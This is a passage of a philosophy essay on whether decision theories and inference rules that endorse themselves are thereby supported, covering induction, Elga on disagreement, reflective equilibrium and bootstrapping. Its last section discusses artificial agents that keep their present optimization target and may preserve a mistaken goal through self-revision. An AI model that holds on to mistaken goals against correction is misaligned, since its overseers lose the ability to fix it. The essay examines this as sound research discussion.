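Rejecting the principle doesn't mean that self-undermining refutes a theory. Meacham thinks it counts against a theory, but as one consideration among many. He acknowledges that his own cohesive theories have counterintuitive consequences too, and that some form of standard decision theory might still be the most plausible overall.

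## Which plainly bad rules endorse themselves?

Plenty of rules that nobody should follow recommend themselves, so recommending itself doesn't show that a theory is correct, even if failing to do so counts against it. These rules recommend themselves for different reasons, and a tougher test would exclude only some of them.

### Rules that cannot fail

The simplest example, from Pettigrew, is the theory that every available option is permissible. It is even strongly self-recommending, because it permits every strategy, including always picking the worst option. We can exclude it by requiring a theory to rank its own use above the alternatives, not just permit it. Maximin would also fail this requirement under complete ignorance, because it then permits every strategy.

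Barker's crystal gazer, whom Lewis quotes in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, could meet the tougher requirement if the ball also showed "Yes" when she asked whether every other method was worse. She calls looking into the ball an "empirical inquiry" into its reliability, but the answer she sees needn't depend on how reliable it is. When she asked whether the ball was reliable, she would see "Yes" if its answers were always true, and also if they were always false.

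We can make any rule endorse itself by adding a clause to it. For example, the rule "choose the most expensive option" endorses itself if we add "but if you are choosing between rules, choose this one." Its advice about everything else is as bad as before.

Expected utility theory has no such clause and ranks strategies only by the options they pick. The crystal gazer, by contrast, could see wrong answers to every other question and still see "Yes" to this one. A fair test must therefore require a theory to evaluate strategies by the same method it uses for ordinary options.

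### Absurd but coherent credences

Expected utility theory passes this fairer test whatever the agent's credences are, as long as they are coherent. Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads, and Carla has a credence of 0.5. Someone offers each of them a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, at a random price between 0 and 1. Ben buys at any price below 0.99 and Carla at any price below 0.5. By the same calculation as for Alice's rain ticket, their strategies have these expected values:

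| Strategy | By Ben's credence (0.99) | By Carla's credence and the true chance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy below 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| Buy below 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.125 |

Ben and Carla each rank their own strategy first. Ben nearly always buys, but he pays an average of 0.495 for tickets that are really worth 0.5, so he would do almost as well by never buying. Carla buys about half as often but pays an average of only 0.25.

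If we measure accuracy with a strictly proper score, each of them also expects their own credence to be the most accurate. Carla's credence matches the true chance, but Ben's expectation follows from strict propriety just as hers does.

More evidence won't necessarily help Ben. If he is certain that the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads on each toss, then even after seeing 50 tails in 100 tosses, he will still have a credence of 0.99 that the next toss will land heads. Conditionalizing requires this, and he expects conditionalizing to be the most accurate way to respond to the evidence. If he had instead started with a 1% credence that the coin was fair, two tails in a row would have made him about 96% confident that it was. Ben endorses conditionalizing in both cases, but it can correct his mistake only in the second.

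### Counterinduction

Someone who has seen a bus arrive late every day will normally expect it to be late tomorrow. A *counterinductivist* expects whatever has usually happened to stop, and so predicts every day that the bus will be on time, and is wrong every day.

This record will not persuade the counterinductivist to give up the rule, even though people often judge methods of inference by their track records, as Lipton observes in *Tracking Track Records*. The counterinductivist will reason that the rule has nearly always failed, that what has nearly always happened is about to stop, and that the rule will therefore succeed next time. By this reasoning, every further failure makes the rule look more promising.

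The usual defence of induction has the same form. Induction has worked so far, so we should expect it to go on working. Unlike the theory that permits everything, both rules could have failed to endorse themselves. Induction would predict its own failure if it had usually failed, and counterinduction would predict its own failure if it had usually succeeded. They endorse themselves because induction has usually succeeded and counterinduction has usually failed, and the dispute is over which kind of record is evidence of future success.

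In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues that this kind of circularity is harmful because it leaves the rule of induction indeterminate. He concludes that there are no universal rules of induction, and that particular facts about a subject justify the inferences we make about it. This would explain why something like counterinduction is occasionally sensible. If the first 20 cards drawn from a shuffled pack of 26 red and 26 black are all red, the next has an 81% chance of being black. You should expect black because 26 of the 32 remaining cards are black, not because of a general rule that patterns are about to end.

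### An invalid rule that supports itself

Haack (1976) argues in *The Justification of Deduction* that attempts to justify deduction face similar problems. One example is *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer *B* from "if *A* then *B*" and *A*. To show that it never leads from truth to falsehood, we suppose that "if *A* then *B*" and *A* are both true. We then point out that if both are true, *B* is true, and we use modus ponens itself to conclude that *B* is true.

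Haack constructs a parallel argument for an invalid rule, which lets us infer *A* from "if *A* then *B*" and *B*. This rule would take us from "if it has rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it has rained", even if someone had just washed the street. Her argument reads "if … then" as logicians usually do, so that a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false:

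1. Suppose that "if *A* then *B*" and *B* are both true.
2. Since *B* is true, this conditional is true as well: if "if *A* then *B*" is true, then *B* is true. Call it *S*.
3. By the meaning of "if … then", if *A* is true, then *S* is true.
4. Therefore, *A* is true.

The last step infers "*A* is true" from "if *A* is true, then *S* is true" and *S*, which is what the invalid rule allows. The other steps are sound. People who accept the rule will find no mistake in the argument, because anyone who objects to step 4 must already reject the rule. The example shows that we can't justify modus ponens just by giving an argument that uses it, since a bad rule can have an argument of the same kind, but it doesn't show that modus ponens is unjustified.

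Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, accepts that systems other than classical logic can also justify themselves in a circle, and uses induction to choose between them. The rules of classical logic have not led from true premises to a false conclusion in any inference we have checked, so we can infer that they never do. Rules that go beyond classical logic have counterexamples, such as the washed street.

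Huber then gives a deductive argument for induction. Suppose you want to settle eventually on all the true generalisations of the form "all *F*s are *G*" and on no false ones. You can do this by accepting each generalisation until you find a counterexample, provided every relevant fact eventually comes to light. You will never give up a true generalisation, and you will permanently drop each false one. A counterinductivist who rejected generalisations as long as they fitted every observed case would never settle on a true one.

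These arguments give people who already use deduction and induction a good reason to prefer them to the alternatives. They won't convince a counterinductivist, who will take the perfect record of classical logic as a sign that it is about to fail. Huber uses deduction and induction to justify each other, each for a different purpose, and doesn't claim to justify both at once.

### Must a policy be dogmatic about itself?

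Adam Elga argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that a method of forming beliefs must endorse itself. Suppose that after you see lightning and then a rainbow, method M requires one set of beliefs and method N requires a different set. Suppose M also requires you to switch to N as soon as you see lightning. If you then see a rainbow, you can't follow both of M's instructions. The same problem arises whenever a method recommends a rival that gives different advice.

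Elga concludes that a *fundamental* policy, meaning one that no other policy governs, "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". Less basic rules needn't be dogmatic. A doctor can abandon a checklist that keeps missing illnesses, because she has a broader method for judging checklists. But her broadest method can't consistently recommend abandoning itself.

Elga gives the example of a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* rates toasters and cars rigorously but always rates itself the best consumer magazine. Elga thinks the editors can reasonably reply that they can't offer their ratings as good advice while claiming that a magazine with contrary ratings gives better advice. This clears them of favouritism, but it also means that any consistent magazine would rate itself best, even if its advice about toasters were bad.

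Elga's argument is a problem for *conciliatory* views of disagreement, on which you should become less confident in a belief if people as capable and well informed as you reject it. Christensen (2013) gives an example in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*. Suppose the arguments for some philosophical theory would by themselves make you 0.9 confident in it. Many philosophers you respect reject the theory, so on the conciliatory view you should lower your confidence to 0.52. But many philosophers you respect also reject the conciliatory view, so you should become less confident in that too. You should then suspect that you have given disagreement too much weight and raise your confidence in the theory above 0.52, which the conciliatory view doesn't allow.

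According to Elga, this refutes such views. It wouldn't help if every philosopher came to accept them, since the views would still give inconsistent advice for possible situations where experts rejected them.

A compromise between the two sides is possible but strange. Suppose Connie is certain of the conciliatory view and then meets an equally good philosopher who is certain that we should ignore disagreement. She lowers her credence in her view to 0.5. The conciliatory view recommends a credence of 0.5 and the other view recommends 1, so she might average the two and move to 0.75. Reweighting the average by her new credence gives 0.625, then about 0.69. Matt Weiner pointed out that the process has a fixed point at 2/3, the solution of *c* = 0.5*c* + (1 − *c*). Christensen objects to the reasoning behind the average because the more confident Connie is in her view, the more reason it gives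 her to doubt it.

### Replies to Elga

Elga's solution is to be conciliatory about everything except disagreement itself. He doesn't think this exception is arbitrary, since every consistent fundamental policy must exempt itself. Christensen replies that you would then have to be certain of your answer to a hard philosophical question, even if you knew more talented philosophers disagreed. You have no reason to think that you are unusually reliable on this one topic, or that you happened to get it right.

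Christensen also shows that Elga's argument threatens much weaker principles. Suppose you think about a complicated question for ten minutes and reach an answer, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have studied it at length and independently agreed on the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But a general principle that requires this could also apply to your belief in the principle itself, so the argument would refute it too.

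Bryan Frances proposes following a conciliatory principle without believing it, on the grounds that it is at least close to the truth. Christensen points out that the same problem arises again, because philosophers who reject the principle also deny that it is close to the truth.

A better reply is that conciliatory views contradict themselves only if doubts about a rule should affect how far you follow it. Otherwise, you can keep your credence in the philosophical theory at 0.52 while doubting the view that led you to put it there. Christensen thinks doubts should have this effect, and that defenders of conciliatory views can hardly deny it. Those defenders think disagreement matters because it gives you a reason to doubt your own reasoning.

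Christensen concludes that the ideals of rational belief sometimes conflict. Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis and then learns that she was severely sleep-deprived and on drugs that distort judgement. She should become less confident even if her reasoning was in fact perfect, although her confidence will then be lower than the test results justify. Similarly, a correct policy might sometimes require people to doubt it, and then whatever they believed would fall short of some ideal. The drawback of this answer is that rational credences may not be coherent. For instance, it could be rational to be less than certain of a logical truth after an expert logician has denied it.

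Crystal gazing fully endorses itself, but if Christensen is right, even the best policy for forming beliefs might not. Elga's view implies instead that every consistent fundamental policy endorses itself, including the bad ones.

### How hard is the test to pass?

Lewis thought that whether immodesty is a reason to trust a method "depends on the competition". He thought any immodest method deserves more trust than any that isn't immodest, but that choosing between immodest methods requires other grounds.

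The first part of this claim is plausible only for methods that we would otherwise consider acceptable, because under Carnap's measure of accuracy the terrible λ = 0 method can be immodest when more sensible λ-methods are not.

A strict theory such as expected utility theory could easily have recommended against itself, because it forbids almost every strategy. If it ranked strategies even slightly differently from the way it ranks options, it would probably rank a strategy it forbids above those it allows, as risk-weighted theory does in the Allais case.

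Whether a rule endorses itself also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose you are 70% confident of rain and measure accuracy by absolute error. If the only alternatives are credences of 0.5 and 0.6, you will rate your own credence best. If 0.8 is also an alternative, you will rate it above your own. The range of decisions the agent might face matters too, since risk-weighted theory endorses its own choice whenever the agent knows which problem is coming.

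A rule that judges itself by the same standard as everything else can still endorse itself by luck if it has few rivals. One example is the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If we call this rule "alphabetical choice", it ranks itself above causal and evidential decision theory. But if we add "aleatory choice", the rule of deciding by dice, alphabetical choice ranks that rule above itself.

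But a strict rule can also beat every rival by its own standard and still be terrible. Suppose a rule requires the option with the *lowest* expected utility. Under this rule, the patient with two possible illnesses should take Medicine 1. If the pharmacy might be shut, the rule also favours the strategy of picking Medicine 1, because that strategy has the lower expected utility.

The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself also works for *minimising* expected utility, with the same assumptions and against the same rivals, because a strategy's expected utility is lowest when each pick is the worst available. A rule that always chooses the worst option therefore passes a test that Buchak's risk-weighted theory fails. The test checks whether a theory ranks strategies consistently with the way it ranks options, and reversing both rankings preserves that consistency.

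## Is surviving one's own reflection evidence of being correct?

A terrible theory can endorse itself, as the rule of minimising expected utility does. Self-endorsement might still be evidence that a theory is correct, though not proof, just as many medical tests are informative despite sometimes giving wrong results. Some moral philosophers have gone further and based the authority of morality on *reflective endorsement*, the approval we give to one of our own rules or dispositions after examining it by our own standards.

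### A moral sense that approves of itself

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traces our moral judgements to sympathy with the people whom a person's character affects. He then points out that we approve of sympathy too, and he expects our moral sense to gain "new force" when we examine its source and find it admirable. If we had found that we disapprove of cruelty only to impress other people, we might take our disapproval less seriously.

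In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), Christine Korsgaard finds a general test in this passage. A mental faculty's verdicts have authority over us if the faculty gives a favourable verdict when we apply it to itself. On her reading, Hume thought that our faculty of reasoning fails this test because our confidence shrinks at every step when we ask how likely our reasoning is to be right, then how likely that estimate is to be right, and so on. The moral sense passes, so the test can at least distinguish between two faculties.

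Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who had considered the objection that it seems trivial for us to prefer a moral sense that favours benevolence to one that favours malice if we are using the same moral sense we are judging. A creature with a malicious moral sense would presumably approve of its own too. Hutcheson replied that we can judge a moral sense only from some point of view, such as that of the moral sense itself, benevolence towards others or our own interest.

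In his later work, Hume argued that morality also serves self-interest, because benevolent feelings are pleasant and make other people like us. A malicious moral sense might approve of itself, but people would probably dislike anyone who had it. Passing the tests of both self-approval and self-interest is more impressive than passing one, because the two could have given different results.

Hume thought an act is vicious because we disapprove of it. In his view, this approval doesn't reveal a moral truth independent of us, and we can only ask whether we should be glad to have such feelings. If every point of view from which we could challenge morality supports it, we have no reason left to doubt it.

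Korsgaard thinks we should examine particular acts as well as dispositions. In her example, a lawyer's client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves it to his worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer hates injustice and would hate herself for destroying the will. But she has read Hume, and believes she feels this way only because unjust acts *generally* damage a system that everyone needs. Destroying this will in secret would do the system no damage, so she thinks her disapproval doesn't fit the case, and would cure herself of it if she could. Like a causal decision theorist who has taken the one-boxing pill, she can see why the disposition is useful without accepting the act it leads to.

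Korsgaard therefore follows Kant in holding that we should test each impulse as it arises by asking whether we could will acting on it as a law. An impulse that passes is a reason to act. On this view, endorsement *constitutes* correctness instead of being evidence of it, so if we reflect properly and endorse an act, we must have a reason for it.

G. A. Cohen challenged this view with the case of a Mafioso who seems able to endorse his criminal way of life on reflection. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends Korsgaard by arguing that immoral acts result from inadequate reflection. That defence has to define adequate reflection as something other than reflection that leads to morality, or no example could count against the view.

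### Adjusting rules and judgements to fit each other

Agreement with our own judgements plays a similar role in Nelson Goodman's account of logic. As the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, Goodman proposed in 1955 that we justify an inference by showing that it conforms to a rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits our judgements about which inferences are acceptable. If a rule and a judgement conflict, we give up whichever we are less attached to. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but thought the circle was harmless.

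John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and used it to work out principles of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* focuses on the version he and Norman Daniels developed for moral and political philosophy.

We can also apply the method to decision theories. People who share Allais's preferences and find the Independence axiom compelling can't keep both, so they must decide which to give up. This is a harder test than self-recommendation because it compares a theory with judgements that don't come from the theory. The rule of minimising expected utility fails it, since hardly anyone thinks a patient should choose the medicine with the worse prospects.

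Goodman held that the fit between rules and judgements is all the justification a rule of inference needs. On this view, the fit makes a rule justified, which is weaker than making it true. We could use Rawls's method to look for independent moral truths, with our considered judgements as evidence. But in his later political constructivism, Rawls held that principles are justified because they result from a correct procedure, whether or not they match an independent moral order.

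The method assumes that people won't settle on bad rules. Stich and Nisbett, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, use psychological evidence to argue that they do, and that Goodman's standard would count plainly invalid rules as justified. Suppose a gambler always expects black after a run of reds because he thinks the colours have to even out, and this rule fits all his judgements about roulette. His rule and his judgements are in equilibrium, but the wheel is no more likely to land on black than before. Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium as a criterion of good reasoning, along with the philosophical tradition it came from.

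A defender of the method can reply that the gambler hasn't finished reflecting, and should consider probability theory and the records of past spins. That would be enough to correct most people, but a counterinductivist, who expects past patterns to stop, could study the same records and draw the opposite conclusion. More reflection helps only if we already learn from evidence in a reasonable way.

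### Tests that a rule cannot fail

Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, discusses Jonathan Vogel's case of a driver called Roxanne, who relies on her petrol gauge. The gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it does. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and this conclusion, she infers that the gauge was right. After many days of this, she has a long list of successes and infers that the gauge is reliable.

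Roxanne's reasoning, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*, is a problem for *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Since the gauge is reliable, her beliefs about the tank are justified, and everything she infers from them seems to be justified too. Yet she would have had the same perfect record with a broken gauge.

Titelbaum suggests that the trouble is what he calls a no-lose investigation, which can justify a claim but cannot undermine it. Stewart Cohen thought more broadly that bootstrapping is possible whenever a theory lets us learn from a source before we are justified in believing it is reliable. We could avoid bootstrapping by requiring that justification first, but Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that this over-intellectualises knowledge. A small child can presumably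 learn by looking that a cup has milk in it, without having any opinion about whether eyesight is reliable.

If a crystal ball always shows "Yes" when asked whether it is reliable, asking it is a no-lose investigation, since the ball cannot fail. It is less clear whether the proof that expected utility theory recommends itself is also a no-lose investigation. The result is mathematically guaranteed, so in one sense the theory could not have failed. But someone who hasn't worked through the proof doesn't know how it will turn out, and risk-weighted theory fails the same sort of test. The proof is therefore informative if enough wrong theories would have failed.

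### Using a rule to defend itself

An argument that has its conclusion among its premises gives nobody a new reason to accept that conclusion. Some philosophers are more tolerant of *rule-circular* arguments, which use a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable.

In 1984, James van Cleve offered an argument for induction, which Norton sets out and criticises. Its premise is that most of the inductive inferences someone has drawn from true premises have had true conclusions, and it concludes that most inductive inferences from true premises have true conclusions. The step from premise to conclusion is itself inductive, but van Cleve thought that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer hasn't first shown that the method is reliable.

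The track record in van Cleve's argument could have been bad, unlike Roxanne's, because we predict that bread will nourish us and then eat it, whereas she checks the gauge only against itself. However, the argument justifies its conclusion only if induction is reliable, so it can't help anyone who is unsure about that. Counterinductivists can give a parallel argument for their own rule. On van Cleve's view, their argument fails because their rule is unreliable, but they won't accept that explanation.

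Norton also doubts the premise. He thinks most natural inductive inferences are poor, because without statistics and controlled studies people see patterns in random data and credit useless treatments for recoveries that happened by chance. Job de Grefte defends the more modest claim that induction can give us justified beliefs if it is reliable, even if nobody can produce an argument that it is. Norton accepts that reliabilists can avoid the problem of induction this way, but he does not accept that they have solved it.

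Paul Boghossian defends rule-circular arguments for the most basic rules of logic. He holds that we may use such a rule without first defending it if being disposed to use it is part of understanding the words involved. For example, people who never used modus ponens wouldn't mean *if* by "if". This would exclude Haack's invalid rule, because we can understand "if" without using that rule. Boghossian concedes that a rule-circular argument won't persuade someone who doubts the rule. His defence does little for decision theories, since people can understand what a choice is and still reject expected utility theory.

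Eliezer Yudkowsky admits that his justification for trusting his methods of reasoning is eventually circular. He thinks we have to examine our minds with the minds we have, but that no belief should be immune from this examination. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If we could learn the mass by trusting the paper, we could learn about the world without observing it. We have a plausible account of how the human brain would come to be right, since natural selection would have removed brains that drew the opposite lesson from experience, but we have no such account for the paper.

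Yudkowsky considers the worry that most possible minds would still be mistaken after making themselves consistent on reflection. He answers that human minds are not a random sample, because they evolved. He doesn't claim that this would convince a mind that reasoned in the opposite way. The answer also supports induction better than it supports decision theory. Our ancestors needed to learn where to find food, but they never faced a nearly perfect predictor, so evolution gives us little reason to trust our reactions to Newcomb's problem.

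### How much should a pass raise our confidence?

We can make the question more precise with some made-up numbers. Suppose we give a theory a 0.2 probability of being correct, and then find out that it recommends itself. If every correct theory passes and a proportion *f* of wrong theories pass, the new probability is

*P*(correct given a pass) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × *f*)

Suppose a theory has a 0.2 probability of being correct before we check whether it endorses itself, and that a correct theory is certain to pass. If 90% of wrong theories also pass, passing raises the probability to only about 0.22. If 10% of them pass, the probability rises to about 0.71. If they all pass, it stays at 0.2, as it should after a no-lose investigation, which could not have counted against the theory.

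These figures assume that a correct theory can't fail the test. Parfit's examples of self-effacing theories suggest that it sometimes can, for instance if other people penalise its users. The table shows the results if only 70% of correct theories would pass.

| Correct theories that pass | Wrong theories that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.22 | 0 |
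| 100% | 10% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.08 |

In the third row, passing counts *against* a theory, because wrong theories pass more often than correct ones. This could happen if most wrong theories were very permissive and the correct theory was strict. Failing also no longer refutes a theory, and it lowers the theory's probability only if correct theories are more likely to pass than wrong ones.

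We can't easily say what proportion of wrong theories would pass, because the answer depends on which theories we count. Every risk-weighted theory that Pettigrew and colleagues tried failed in every combination they calculated. If those are the main rivals, expected utility theory's success is strong evidence for it. But it is no evidence against minimising expected utility, which passes under the same assumptions. If one theory seemed twice as likely as another and both were certain to pass, it should still seem twice as likely afterwards. We reject the minimising rule because it gives awful advice, so we also need our judgements about particular choices.

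How strongly a pass supports a theory also depends on how people arrived at the theory. If philosophers notice that a theory undermines itself and revise it until it doesn't, the revised theory will pass whether or not it is correct, so its pass is mainly evidence that they revised it properly. A pass is stronger evidence for a theory that people proposed for other reasons, such as expected utility theory.

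### Are there facts about the correct decision theory?

A probability of 0.2 that a theory is correct makes sense only if a theory can be correct. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. It compares the dispute to one about which programming language is best, rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene.

The post begins with the natural thought that one theory is better than another if its recommendations lead to better outcomes. It then lists eight ways to make this precise, which can favour different theories. One is to ask what would happen if a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem wouldn't have foreseen the miracle, so taking both boxes would pay more. Another is to compare people who actually take one box with those who take both,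 and the first group ends up richer. We could also ask which theory people should adopt, or which one programmers should build into a machine. The post argues that once we have chosen a question, there is nothing left to debate.

The post also gives a reason to doubt our intuitions about cases with perfect predictors. If you fell off the Empire State Building, "floating decision theory" would recommend floating gently to the ground. We wouldn't praise the theory for this advice, because you can't follow it. Similarly, if a predictor can't be wrong, you can only take the number of boxes it predicted. A commenter replied that you should float if you really have that option, and that a decision theory only has to deal with the options you have.

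Another commenter compared decision theory with chemistry before the discovery of the elements. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had their own ways of thinking about materials, and none might have seemed best. Modern chemistry turned out far more accurate and useful than any of them. A third commenter answered that this comparison works if we want a theory for building useful agents, but most debates about decision theory seem to be about an independent fact of rationality.

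Realists can accept that the post's eight questions are different and still think there is another question, which is what the agent has most reason to do. Some anti-realists object that we don't need facts about reasons to explain why people make the judgements they do. Korsgaard points out that this argument would also eliminate reasons for belief, including any reason to believe the argument. But she isn't a realist. She thinks realists never discover independent facts about reasons, and only believe in them because they are already confident in their own judgements.

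If realists are right, self-recommendation can be evidence, but they need to explain why correct theories would recommend themselves more often than wrong ones. Pettigrew and colleagues' premise that using the correct theory can't be irrational would explain this in the cases it covers. Realists might also look for agreement between very different inquirers, which a theory's approval of itself can't replace. Korsgaard describes Bernard Williams's suggestion that if we and aliens with very different senses came to agree about physics, we would have reason to think that we were all finding out what the world is like.

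If anti-realists are right, surviving reflection is not evidence that a theory is correct, but failing to survive it can still matter. Investors have conflicting standards if they want their stockbroker to do something that their own decision theory forbids them to do, whether or not there are facts about which theory is correct. Someone who extended Korsgaard's view to decision theory could say that a theory is correct *for an agent* if it survives that agent's reflection. A causal decision theorist and a defender of functional decision theory could then both be right about Newcomb's problem, though most people on either side would deny this.

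### Would an artificial agent correct its own theory?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can't leave the choice of decision theory to a sufficiently intelligent machine and count on it to reach the correct one by reflection. They distinguish an agent's ability from its *optimization target*, which combines its preferences with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. An agent has good reason to get better at hitting its present target, but by default it won't adopt a different one.

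Their main example is the successor that CDT would install, which remains open to blackmail by anyone who can predict it from its original code. This works as a counterexample to the claim that self-revision always leads to a good theory. But calling the successor bad requires a standard other than its own, since by its own standard paying the blackmailer is the best option. Defenders of policy-based theories have such a standard, but causal decision theorists may think the agent is right to pay, and so deny that it has made a mistake about rational choice.

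The argument is less conclusive about machines that don't evaluate everything with one formula. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their religion usually start to doubt it while they are still religious. They notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the story of creation makes little sense even if God exists. They can correct themselves because they have many beliefs and standards, some of which conflict. An ideal CDT agent evaluates every proposed decision theory by its causal effects, so it has no other standard that could conflict with that one. A machine that considered arguments and examples as philosophers do might give up CDT, but it might also be persuaded to give up a better theory.

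A machine that has stopped revising itself also hasn't necessarily found a good theory. It might be preserving a mistaken goal, or refusing to change without a proof that Löb's theorem prevents it from finding. The theory an agent settles on can also depend on when it starts revising itself. If one CDT agent rewrites itself just before Newcomb's predictor scans it and another does so just afterwards, they will choose differently, and each will go on endorsing its own rule. If there is a single correct decision theory, at least one of them has settled on the wrong one. If agents that started with very different theories all arrived at the same one, that would be better evidence that it was correct, unless they all started with the same mistake.
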